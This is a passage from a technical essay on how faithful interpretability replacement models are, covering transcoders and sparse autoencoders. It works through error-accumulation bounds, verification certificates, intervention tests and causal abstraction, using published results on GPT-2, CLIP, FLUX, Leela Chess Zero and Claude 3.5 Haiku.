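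Verification-aware training reduced the median proved limit by about 90%. The retrained SAE also used fewer features, with 13.9 active on an average sentence instead of 74.4, although nothing in the training explicitly rewarded sparsity. Ladner and Althoff also report that the volume of the error set shrank by a factor of about $10^{779}$. This restates the 90% reduction, because shrinking each of 768 dimensions by 90% shrinks the volume by a factor of $10^{768}$.

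Retraining lowered the median proved error limit to about 50, which implies that it was roughly 500 before. The boxes are far smaller, with a median radius of 0.69. A stand-in that ignored its input and always returned the centre of the box would therefore be within 0.69 of the original activation in the median case, though it would explain nothing, like a recorded error node. An error limit some 70 times the box's radius is too large to show how the activation changes from one paraphrase to another. The worst of the 768 coordinates sets the limit, so the SAE may do much better on most of them.

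The benefit also depends on the size of the box. In a separate test, Ladner and Althoff gave every sentence a box of the same radius. The table shows the median limit they could prove.

| Radius | Standard training | Adversarial training | Verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 174 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

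At a radius of 0.01, where the box contains little besides the original activation, both kinds of retraining almost triple the limit. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to a trade-off, also seen in adversarial training, between accuracy on ordinary inputs and robustness to altered ones. A researcher explaining a single prompt may be better off with the standard SAE.

### Which features are sure to remain

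An auditor reads the features, so Ladner and Althoff also ask which of them stay among the 20 most active throughout the box. A feature is sure to stay if the ranges found in step 1 show that fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value.

Only two or three of the original top 20 passed this test, even after retraining. The true number could be higher, because the test assumes that a feature can be at its lowest value while its rivals are all at their highest, even though these values may occur at different corners of the box.

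Some of the features probably should change, because a faithful SAE should reflect whatever changed inside the model. GPT-2 predicts a different next token for 21% of the paraphrases that replace a single word. Ladner and Althoff conclude that GPT-2's own lack of robustness reasonably explains the low number of stable features.

That may be part of the explanation, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 21% comes from real paraphrases, while the two or three features have to survive at every point in a box, and most of those points aren't real paraphrases. The top token may also change because two tokens were nearly tied, without a large internal change. A fairer test would compare the features between paraphrases that change GPT-2's prediction and paraphrases that don't.

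An auditor needs a small δ as well as stable features. Ladner and Althoff give the example of an SAE whose biases keep the same harmless features active on every input, however dangerous the request.

Even a small δ doesn't show that the features are complete, as Ladner and Althoff acknowledge. A concept may have no feature of its own because its effect on the layer's output is smaller than δ, or because nothing in the box activates it. The SAE may also represent it as a mixture of features with unrelated labels, where an auditor would probably miss it.

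The method doesn't cover cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which Ladner and Althoff leave for future work. A CLT's reconstruction at layer 10 depends on features that read the residual stream at layers 1 to 10, so a verifier would need a single region that covers the activations at all ten layers jointly. Separate boxes for each layer would allow combinations of activations that no single prompt produces, much as bounding $f$ and $g$ separately allows them to have different inputs. Even with per-layer transcoders, each proof starts from activations recorded in the original network. In a replacement model, errors from earlier layers could push the activations outside the box, and the proof would no longer apply.

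## From single layers to the whole model

Certificates for single layers don't limit the error in a replacement model's final logits, because each layer also receives the errors of the layers before it. Limiting the logit error also requires a limit on how much later layers can amplify the error each layer adds.

### How errors accumulate

Let $r^{\ell}$ be the original network's residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $s^{\ell}$ the replacement model's. Write $F_\ell(r)$ for everything the original's layer adds to a stream $r$, with attention and the MLP taken together, and $G_\ell(s)$ for what the replacement's layer adds to $s$. Then

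$$s^{\ell} - r^{\ell} = (s^{\ell-1} - r^{\ell-1}) + G_\ell(s^{\ell-1}) - F_\ell(r^{\ell-1}).$$

The distance between the streams, $e_\ell = \|s^{\ell} - r^{\ell}\|$, covers all token positions together because attention can carry an error from one position to another.

The last two terms involve different layers and different inputs. Adding and subtracting $F(s)$ separates the two effects:

$$G(s) - F(r) = [G(s) - F(s)] + [F(s) - F(r)].$$

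In the first bracket, both layers receive the replacement's stream and use the same attention heads, so the bracket is just the transcoder's error on that stream. Suppose this is at most δ. The second bracket is the original layer's response to an altered input. Suppose that moving the input by some distance never moves the layer's output by more than $L$ times that distance. Mathematicians call the smallest such $L$ the Lipschitz constant. It follows that

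$$e_\ell \le (1 + L)\,e_{\ell-1} + \delta.$$

The 1 is there because the old error stays in the stream. The layer's response to that error adds at most $L$ times the error, and the transcoder adds δ.

Adding and subtracting $G(r)$ instead gives the same inequality, but δ and $L$ then refer to different things.

| Term added and subtracted | Where the transcoder's error must be at most δ | Whose sensitivity $L$ measures |
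|---|---|---|
| $F(s)$ | On the replacement's own activations | The original's |
| $G(r)$ | On the original's activations | The replacement's |

The version with $G(r)$ looks more convenient where $L$ is finite, because researchers normally measure reconstruction error on the original's activations. JumpReLU transcoders have no finite $L$, so this version fails for them. When a feature crosses its threshold, the output may jump by 1 after the input moves by only 0.001 or 0.000001, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1,000 in the first case and a million in the second. TopK transcoders have the same problem, but plain ReLU transcoders don't.

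A checker could handle the jumps separately. JumpReLU is a shifted ReLU plus a step of height τ, so a feature with output vector $w$ contributes a jump of at most $\tau\|w\|$ when it switches. If $J$ is the sum of these jumps over all features that might switch, the inequality becomes

$$e_\ell \le (1 + L)\,e_{\ell-1} + \delta + J,$$

where $L$ now ignores the steps. With ten such features, each with a jump of 1, $J$ could be as large as 10 and would swamp a δ of 0.1.

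The version with $F(s)$ avoids this because an ordinary MLP is continuous, but the jumps then count towards δ. By the earlier argument about thresholds, δ is at least half the size of the jump on a continuous region that includes the threshold.

It also requires a limit, δ, on the transcoder's error at activations that the checker can't locate until it has bounded that error. The checker can solve this by going through the layers in order. The streams entering layer 1 are identical, so the checker needs δ only on the original's activations. If the streams entering layer 2 are at most 0.1 apart, it then proves a limit for every stream within 0.1 of the original's, and it repeats this for each later layer. These regions grow with depth, and a larger region usually means a larger δ.

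### An example with twelve layers

If every layer has the same δ and $L$, and the two streams start out equal, applying the inequality $n$ times gives

$$e_n \le \delta\left[1 + (1+L) + \cdots + (1+L)^{n-1}\right] = \delta\,\frac{(1+L)^n - 1}{L}.$$

With δ = 0.1 and $L$ = 0.5, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.25 after two and 0.475 after three. After 12 layers it is

$$0.1 \times \frac{1.5^{12} - 1}{0.5} \approx 25.7.$$

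The result depends far more on $L$ and the number of layers than on δ. The table keeps δ at 0.1.

| $L$ | Bound after 12 layers | Bound after 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 13.4 |
| 0.5 | 25.7 | about 17,000 |
| 1 | 409.5 | about 27 million |

Whether 25.7 is a large error depends on the size of the stream and on how the network uses it. Suppose the output layer computes each logit by multiplying the final stream by a vector of length 1, with no normalisation. The bound then allows any logit to be off by 25.7. Guaranteeing that "basketball" stays first on the Michael Jordan prompt requires every logit to be within about 0.3 of the original's, so δ would have to be about 0.0012.

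Errors in early layers add the most to the bound. The first layer's error passes through 11 more layers and can grow by a factor of $1.5^{11}$, or about 86, so it accounts for a third of the total. Halving δ in the first layer lowers the bound by 4.3, while halving it in the last lowers it by 0.05. A researcher who can add only a limited number of features should therefore consider adding them to the early layers, even if the later transcoders have larger errors.

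### Why the bound can be far too high

The formula assumes that every layer amplifies errors as much as its Lipschitz constant allows. Suppose each layer of the original halves its stream, so $F(r) = -0.5r$. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.5, so the formula still gives 25.7. But each layer also halves any error already in the stream, so if each transcoder adds an error of 0.1, the total can never exceed 0.2.

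Now suppose that $F(r) = 0.5r$ and all the new errors point in the same direction. The error after 12 layers really is 25.7. The two networks have the same δ and the same $L$, so no formula that uses only those two numbers can give a tighter bound. A checker would have to bound $r + F(r)$ as a whole to establish that the first network shrinks errors.

Errors also rarely point the same way. With $L = 0$, twelve errors of length 0.1 add up to 1.2 if they all point the same way, but only to about 0.35 if they are at right angles to each other. $L$ describes the most sensitive direction at the most sensitive point. Attention weights depend on products of activations, and normalisation may divide by a small number, so a transformer can be far more sensitive in this worst case than on typical text.

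We can't determine from the bound whether the true error is small, so for now the best evidence comes from running replacement models and measuring their error.

### Three ways to run a replacement

The CLTs' reconstruction errors are about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If these figures measure squared distance, as the training loss does, the error vectors are typically about 34% and 47% as long as the true MLP outputs. Neither version of the inequality can use these errors as δ, because they are averages over the original model's activations.

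Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested directly how much the inputs matter. They trained a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, then replaced its MLPs under three protocols:

- **Clean-input:** every transcoder reads the residual stream that the original network computed.
- **Error-propagating:** every transcoder reads the stream that earlier transcoders have altered, as in a real replacement model.
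- **Single-layer:** one transcoder replaces one MLP, and the other MLPs stay in place.

They trained transcoders to match the original model's final output distribution instead of the usual target, each MLP's output. If each transcoder had learned what its MLP does, the three protocols should give similar results. The table shows how much per-layer transcoders raised the prediction loss above the original model's 2.71.

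| Protocol used in training | Loss increase under the same protocol | Loss increase under another protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean-input) |
| Single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four layers at once) |

An increase of 2.9 makes the correct next token about 18 times less likely on (geometric) average. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

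Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with propagating errors learn to compensate for each other. Suppose the first transcoder's output is 10% too small, and the second learns to multiply its input by 1/0.9. Together they give the right output, but when the second is given the original model's residual stream, its output is 11% too large. This pair would pass a test of the whole model, although neither transcoder matches its MLP.

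This weakens the case for judging a replacement by its final output alone. A small loss increase may mean that the layers are individually accurate, or that training has made their errors cancel out. A researcher who reads the features of one layer needs to know which is true. The simplest way to find out is to run the same transcoders under all three protocols.

With transcoders trained one layer at a time, replacing all four layers raised the loss 4.3 to 5.2 times as much as replacing one, if the matching ends of the two ranges belong to the same transcoders. For small differences, loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Four equal errors pointing the same way would therefore raise it about 16 times as much as one, and four unrelated errors about four times as much. The measured ratio is much closer to four, so errors in this model seem to accumulate more like unrelated errors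 than like the worst case, though four layers are too few to show how they would accumulate over 50.

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested their own method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). It splits each of the original's weight matrices into a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, and uses only a few of them on each input. VPD increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols. The best transcoders did better when tested as they had been trained, but VPD had no comparable collapse. One reason is that VPD keeps the original's architecture and nonlinearities and switches off parts of the weights, so it doesn't need to approximate an MLP with a different kind of function. Its training also switches off parts in many combinations, which exposes it to many kinds of altered activations.

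### Replacing many layers of an image model

The effect of depth is easier to see in image models. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) worked with CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of possible categories. Its image network has 12 layers and represents each picture as a set of patch tokens plus one class token. The classifier uses only the class token at the end.

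The CLTs were trained on the original network's activations, and errors were then allowed to pass from layer to layer. The table gives the percentage of pictures that ViT-B/32, one version of the network, classified correctly after CLTs replaced its MLPs for all tokens. The layers are numbered 0 to 11.

| Layers replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 43.1% | 80.4% |
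| 10–11 | 61.2% | 43.1% | 80.6% |
| 7–11 | 62.1% | 43.1% | 80.4% |
| 3–11 | 54.8% | 41.3% | 75.4% |
| 0–11 | 51.1% | 39.1% | 68.9% |

The damage comes from the early layers, although the CLT's local errors on CIFAR-100 were largest around layers 7 to 9. It explained about 86% of the variance there, compared with at least 96% at layer 0. The greater damage from early layers fits the inequality, in which an early error has more layers to grow through. The classifier's design is probably also part of the cause. An error in a patch token can affect the answer only if attention carries it to the class token, and there are few chances for that in the last layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues also replaced the MLPs for the class token alone, in all 12 layers, and accuracy stayed close to the original's.

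Like prediction loss, accuracy can hide errors, because gains on some pictures can offset losses on others. Some replacements here scored slightly higher than the original. Still, the results show that a CLT does not always do better when errors build up. With all layers and tokens replaced, per-layer transcoders were slightly more accurate than CLTs on all three datasets (70.1% against 68.9% on ImageNet-100, for example), whereas the CLT did better in the 18-layer language model.

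In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) replaced 32 MLPs at once in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text. The model starts with random noise and removes it in four steps, running the whole network at each step. The first 19 of its 57 blocks have separate MLPs for image and text. The researchers replaced both MLPs in the first 16 blocks and left the other 41 unchanged.

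Mazur and colleagues compared the two models' final latents, the numbers that a decoder turns into the picture, on 512 prompts with no error terms. The average cosine similarity was 0.78. For two latents of equal length, that means the distance between them is about two-thirds of that length. The pictures kept their overall composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Mazur and colleagues consider the transcoders faithful enough for circuit analysis. That seems fair for a hypothesis about where an object appears in a picture, but the replacement would be a poor guide for testing one about a fine texture.

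Their work also includes an unusually clean measurement of how errors grow. They built a local replacement model, with error terms, for a single denoising step and used the original network for the rest. At that step, the two models differ only by rounding.

| Step at which the local replacement model ran | Steps that followed | Mean squared difference in the final latents |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.025 |
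| Second | 2 | 0.0031 |
| Third | 1 | 0.00054 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.000079 |

The squared difference grows about 300-fold from the bottom row to the top, so the distance grows by a factor of about 18, or 2.6 for each further step. This assumes that each step introduces about the same rounding error, which may not be quite true. Even so, the growth shows that "exact by construction" has a practical limit, because the original network can amplify differences far smaller than any transcoder's errors.

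### Replacing attention as well

Most replacement models keep the original's attention heads, which add no error of their own but can amplify errors from earlier layers. If a researcher replaces attention too, each layer has two sources of new error. Let attention have sensitivity $L_A$ and replacement error $\delta_A$, and let the MLP have $L_M$ and $\delta_M$. Applying the inequality twice gives

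$$e_\ell \le (1 + L_M)(1 + L_A)\,e_{\ell-1} + (1 + L_M)\,\delta_A + \delta_M.$$

The MLP in the same layer can amplify the new attention error, but the researcher gets an explanation of why information moves between positions, which the "Aunt Sally" example lacked.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* for Leela Chess Zero, a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Its 15-layer transformer treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens. They trained a transcoder for every MLP and a low-rank sparse attention module, or Lorsa, for every attention layer. Each Lorsa feature has its own attention pattern and carries a single number from some squares to others. Every layer has 16,384 features of each kind, of which 30 are active on any one square.

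In one position, White's queen, protected by a bishop on d3, could give checkmate by taking the pawn on h7. Lin and colleagues found three Lorsa features that carried information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When they cut this connection in all three features, the probability of the winning move fell from 28.8% to 23.4%. Transcoders alone could not have shown how this information reached h7.

The fidelity measurements cover each module separately. On average, the error vector was less than 30% as long as the output vector, and the modules explained more than 60% of the variance. The attention modules did worst in the middle layers. These figures don't show how the network would play with all 30 modules replaced, because errors could build up through the layers and some moves depend on small differences. The causal tests avoid this problem by changing features inside the original network,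 so errors from the other replacement modules can't affect the results.

VPD can decompose any weight matrix, so it doesn't need a separate kind of module for attention. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices in the attention and MLP layers of their small model. In a separate test from the one on MLPs, they kept only the subcomponents that the method rated as having any importance for the input, about 205 of nearly 10,000 per token. The loss was 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the difference represents most of the training.

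### Joining local proofs

Measurements like these cover only the prompts that researchers tried. Ladner and Althoff propose a way to join their certificates for single layers into a proof for a whole language model:

1. Build a set that contains the embeddings of every permitted rewording of a sentence. For each token, take the smallest convex region around the embeddings of its synonyms, and allow every combination.
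2. Draw a box for each later block, based on the activations that sampled rewordings produce there.
3. For each block, compute a set that is certain to contain all its outputs, given any input in its box.
4. Check that this set lies inside the next block's box.
5. Check that each stand-in's error is small enough throughout its own box.

If every check in step 4 succeeds, no permitted rewording can produce an activation outside the boxes, including rewordings that nobody ran. Boxes based only on samples can't guarantee this. The checks resemble those between cut points in hardware, except that here one set of values only has to fit inside another.

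The boxes are still too small, by about a factor of five for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 6, according to Ladner and Althoff. Widening a box can raise the error limits much faster than the width. In Ladner and Althoff's fixed-radius test, widening the boxes from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the median proved limit at least 160-fold. A wider box also produces a wider set of outputs, so the next box has to grow as well.

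They suggest using more computing time to find tighter output sets, or retraining parts of the language model so that small changes have less effect. Confining one block's outputs more tightly can also shrink the boxes after it. Retraining could help a developer who plans to release the retrained model, but not an auditor studying a model already in service, because the proof would apply to the retrained model instead.

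The scheme also follows only the original's activations. This is enough if researchers use the stand-ins to read features while the original does the computing. To cover a replacement model that runs on its own, the boxes must also contain that model's activations, so the checker would need a second containment test at every block, for the transcoder's outputs. Then δ would hold on both models' activations, as the version of the inequality with $F(s)$ requires.

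### Why a cross-layer transcoder has no clean cut

Block-by-block checking works for per-layer transcoders because the residual stream contains everything that later layers need from earlier ones. Given the stream entering layer 5, a checker can compute everything the replacement model does from that layer on.

In a CLT, two runs could have the same stream entering layer 5 and still produce different outputs, because the features active in layers 1 to 4 also write directly to later layers, and those features can differ between the runs.

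The checker could carry that information across the cut. It doesn't need every earlier feature, only the sum of what those features will write to each remaining layer. For a cut just before layer $\ell$, the sum waiting for a later layer $m$ is

$$p^m = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell-1} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to m}\, a^{\ell'}, \qquad m \ge \ell.$$

The stream and all these vectors together are a complete summary. The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 layers, so a cut after the first MLP would need 16 waiting vectors for every token position.

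The original network has nothing to match with the waiting vectors. When it reaches layer 5, it hasn't yet computed any of its layer 10 MLP output, while the CLT may already have computed most of its version. The waiting vectors are like registers with no counterpart in the reference design, so a checker would have to consider many layers together, as sequential equivalence checking considers many clock cycles.

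Writing across layers also changes how errors spread. If errors in the stream turn off a feature at layer 2, every later layer loses that feature's contribution. But features at layer 1 read a stream that has no errors yet, so their contributions to layer 10 are the same as they would be with the original model's activations. The CLT can therefore bypass some of the accumulated error, which may be one reason it beat per-layer transcoders in the 18-layer model. The CLIP results suggest that this benefit isn't reliable.

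### Errors with no known structure

Bounds also become loose when a proof relies on an explanation that leaves something out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied this in very small transformers, with one layer and only attention, trained to find the largest of $K$ numbers. The aim was to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. Trying every input would give the exact accuracy but take a long time. Researchers can shorten the proof by using their understanding of how the model works.

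More understanding did reduce the compute the proofs needed, and the tightness of the bound helped measure how faithful an explanation was. This could be a useful test for replacement models, because an explanation that misses something important should give a weak guarantee. But the paper names "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle.

A simple calculation shows how they compound. Suppose researchers understand most of a weight matrix and have no description of the rest. They can bound the size of the unexplained part, but they have to assume that it acts in the worst way. An attention score involves a product of four matrices: the embeddings of the two tokens, the query matrix and the key matrix. If each explained part has size 1 and each unexplained part has size 0.1, the error in the product can be as large as

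$$1.1^4 - 1 \approx 0.46.$$

Four errors of 10% can compound to an error of 46% within a single layer. The true error may be much smaller, because unexplained parts with no pattern tend to cancel, but the proof can't rely on this cancellation without a description of those parts.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests replacing worst-case bounds with guarantees about typical cases. Results for VPD show how much that choice could matter. When Bushnaq and colleagues partly switched off supposedly unimportant subcomponents at random, the loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.84. They then searched for the most damaging way to switch them off and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

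| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

This decomposition might meet a typical-case guarantee but would certainly fail a worst-case one. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a faithful decomposition needn't withstand every such attack, because a thorough enough search can combine thousands of tiny effects that would never occur together in normal use. But researchers who accept this argument have to state which combinations of changes the replacement must withstand, as well as which prompts it covers.

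## Agreement under intervention

The comparison with hardware is limited mainly because a chip designer can accept a new way of reaching the right outputs, while a researcher builds a replacement model to learn how the original works inside.

Suppose the original network takes a number $x$, computes $h = 2x$ in its first layer and outputs $h + 3$ from its second. The replacement model computes the same $h$, but its second layer doesn't use $h$. It computes $2x + 3$ directly from $x$, which is still in the residual stream. The two networks have the same $h$ and the same output for every input.

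| | $h$ | Original's output | Stand-in's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 5$, nothing changed | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| $x = 5$, $h$ forced to 0 | 0 | 3 | 13 |

An equivalence checker that cut both designs at $h$ would find the difference in the second row, because it would treat $h$ as a free input. It would then discard the difference as a false mismatch, since no real input gives $x = 5$ and $h = 0$. The mismatch is useful to an interpretability researcher because it shows that only the original's answer depends on $h$.

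### Interventions as extra inputs

Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely a replacement responds to internal changes as the original does. We can write this as ε-equivalence with a second input. Let $g(x, j)$ be the stand-in's output on prompt $x$ after a change $j$ to its features, and let $\omega(j)$ be the corresponding change in the original. The requirement is

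$$\|f(x, \omega(j)) - g(x, j)\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in D \text{ and } j \in J.$$

If the set $J$ contains only "change nothing", this is the ordinary output relation. A larger $J$ is harder to satisfy, so a researcher has to specify $J$ as carefully as the set of prompts. The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model has 88 active features on an average token. There are $2^{88}$, or about $3 \times 10^{26}$, ways to switch some of them off, not counting partial changes or other tokens.

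The kind of change matters as well as the number. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests circuits by setting everything outside them to its average value. In early experiments, the researchers tried activation patching, which copies values from a run on another prompt. This made good scores much easier to get, but the circuits looked unsatisfying. The final circuits still fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap should be harmless. The patching guarantee of Hadad and colleagues is stricter in another way, because it covers every value the parts outside a circuit can take across a region of inputs.

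### Causal abstraction

The formal version of this requirement is causal abstraction. It needs two translations between the models. One, $\tau$, turns the original's internal states into the stand-in's. The other is $\omega$, which turns each change to the stand-in into a change to the original. If $F(x, i)$ stands for all the original's internal states and outputs after a change $i$, and $G(x, j)$ for the stand-in's after a change $j$, the condition is

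$$\tau(F(x, \omega(j))) = G(x, j).$$

Changing the original and then translating the result must give the same answer as changing the stand-in directly. In the example above, $\tau$ returns $h$ and the output. Setting $h$ to 0 gives $(0, 3)$ in the original and $(0, 13)$ in the stand-in, so the condition fails.

Researchers often copy the new value from another run, which is called an interchange intervention. With $x = 1$, the original has $h = 2$. Copying that 2 into the run with $x = 5$ gives 5 in the original and 13 in the stand-in. The network does produce the copied value on some input, although that value may never occur together with the rest of the run.

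A transcoder's encoder and decoder are natural candidates for the two translations. The encoder computes feature activations from the original's residual stream, and the decoder turns a change in a feature into a change in the stream. But adding one feature's output vector to the stream can also activate other features, because many encoder directions overlap.

The encoder also loses information. Two streams can have the same feature activations but different reconstruction errors, and if those errors affect later layers, no rule based on features alone can predict the result. The local replacement model adds the errors back as constants, so they stay the same under an intervention. Causal abstraction can therefore hold only approximately for current transcoders. Making $\tau$ more flexible would improve the match, but a translation that can compute almost anything can also hide real differences,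 as in the example where an explanation stores $x$ and the network stores $1/x$.

### How to change a feature in the original

The original network has no CLT features to switch off, so Ameisen and colleagues change what a feature would have written:

1. Run the original on the prompt, record its attention patterns and MLP outputs, and compute the CLT's feature activations.
2. Multiply the chosen feature's activation by some factor, such as 0 to remove it or −1 to reverse it.
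3. Work out how this changes what the feature writes to each layer in a chosen range, and adjust the recorded MLP outputs by that amount.
4. Run the original again with the adjusted outputs held fixed throughout the range. After the range, the MLPs compute freely. The attention patterns keep their recorded values everywhere.

Constrained patching holds the outputs of the patched layers fixed to avoid counting an effect twice. If a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, the change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3 in the original network. In that case, adding both vectors during an ordinary run would exaggerate the feature's effect.

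On the Michael Jordan prompt, suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" features or the "sport" features strongly affected the "basketball" logit but affected the other group of features less. This fits the attribution graph, where the two groups contribute to the logit along parallel paths.

The results for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku were more mixed. The graph shows one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit and left the tens digit unchanged. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

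These experiments are better evidence than matching outputs because the effect appears in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes this point about an experiment in the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where replacing features for Texas with features for California made the model name Sacramento instead of Austin as the capital. The features came from the transcoder but the original model produced the answer, so a transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that didn't appear.

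### Why direct effects almost always pass

Some effects that a graph predicts are nearly certain to appear, however good or bad the CLT is. Suppose feature A has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to feature B, so it contributes 2 to B's input. If B's total input is 3, the graph predicts that removing A will lower it to 1.

To test this, a researcher subtracts A's output vectors from the original's stream, holds attention and the MLPs in between at fixed values, and reads B with the CLT's encoder. A can then affect B only through the linear path that gave the weight of 0.5, so B's input falls to 1 regardless of how the original's MLPs would have responded. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct effects come "for free", and that the match is guaranteed when the patched range extends to the layer where B reads the stream.

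Suppose the graph also predicts that B activates C. For this to hold, the original's own MLPs have to respond to the altered stream as B's output vectors predict, and the CLT can be wrong about that response. Only these knock-on effects test whether the two models work alike.

### How closely the effects match

In a more systematic test of the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the change in the original network's predictions as a KL divergence. A feature's influence score, which adds up all its paths to the output, predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did. The feature's activation was the weakest predictor.

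They then compared, for pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one according to the graph with the relative change in the later feature when they removed the earlier one from the original network. They patched three layers, starting with the one where the removed feature reads the stream. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the graph put the effects in exactly the right order of size.

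A correlation of 0.72 makes the graph useful for choosing which experiments to try, but it is weaker evidence that the graph is right about any particular pair of features. The comparison ignores signs, so the graph would score just as well if a feature it shows as exciting another suppressed it instead. Some of the later features also read the stream inside the patched layers, where direct effects are nearly guaranteed. Limiting the correlation to features beyond those layers would be a cleaner test.

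Ameisen and colleagues also compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. They made the same change to both models at one token position, either by altering an earlier feature or by adding a vector to the residual stream. The vector was either a random direction or one to which a CLT feature responds. In each model, they isolated the effect of the change by subtracting the activations of the unaltered run, then compared the two effects layer by layer. They froze attention in both models.

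One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the effects was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. An appendix gives a wider range of 60% to 80% for the cosine. The two headline figures fit together well. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.8, their normalised squared distance is

$$2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4.$$

The effects in the two models were probably about the same size on average but pointed roughly 37 degrees apart. With an error of 0.4, the difference between them was about 63% as long as the effect itself ($\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$). Ameisen and colleagues call this "reasonably similar", which is fair for predicting the general direction of an effect, but the match is poor for predicting its exact result.

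The mismatch grew in later layers. The directions drifted apart gradually, while the sizes diverged much more, especially for larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes the difference in size. If a change doubles the length of the stream, the original model's next normalisation step divides by a number twice as large, but the local replacement model still divides by the old one. Effects in the replacement model can therefore keep growing where the original would shrink them.

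Neither per-layer transcoders nor the CLT had a clear advantage on this test. Their cosines were similar. Per-layer transcoders had lower squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest versions their error built up slightly faster over several layers.

These results look worse than those of the case studies, where most interventions worked as expected, partly because the case studies used easier tests. The researchers usually changed a whole group of related features at once and checked only whether other groups went up or down. They also tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. Many changes were stronger than simply removing the features. In the acronym example, reversing the feature for "say a word with A in this position" did little, and an effect appeared only at five times that strength. Ameisen and colleagues describe this validation as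 very coarse and say they would ideally be able to predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

### Copenhagen, Denmark and missing steps

Such tests need to detect differences like the one between the two graphs for the Copenhagen prompt. The per-layer graph has a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other, while in the CLT's graph, features at layer 1 write directly to all later layers.

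The two graphs predict different results if a researcher suppresses the Denmark signal halfway through the original model. The later signals should weaken if the chain is real, but mostly survive if the CLT is right, because the layer-1 features have already supplied them. Ameisen and colleagues call the CLT unfaithful here only to the extent that the original model also has this chain. The per-layer graph suggests that it does, but that graph also comes from a replacement model.

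*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* removes this doubt by using a network whose mechanism the researchers wrote themselves. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from four inputs that are each 1 or −1. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1),$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

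Either $e$ or $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and either $g$ or $h$ is 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer computes $i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first layer had become a lookup table. Four features detected the four input combinations for which the answer is true and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. Four more detected pairs that don't differ. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network learned the network's actual second step and read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

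An intervention exposes the difference. With $a = c = 1$ and $b = d = -1$, the original network has $e = g = 1$ and $i = 1$. Setting $e$ to 0 after the first layer changes $i$ to 0 in the original. The CLT should still give $i = 1$, because its first layer has already written the value of $i$.

The researchers trace this shortcut to the sparsity penalty, which uses the length of all a feature's output vectors joined together. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers has a joint length of $\sqrt{16} = 4$. Sixteen separate features with the same activation, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have a total length of 16. The penalty is therefore smaller when one feature writes to extra layers than when new features activate in those layers.

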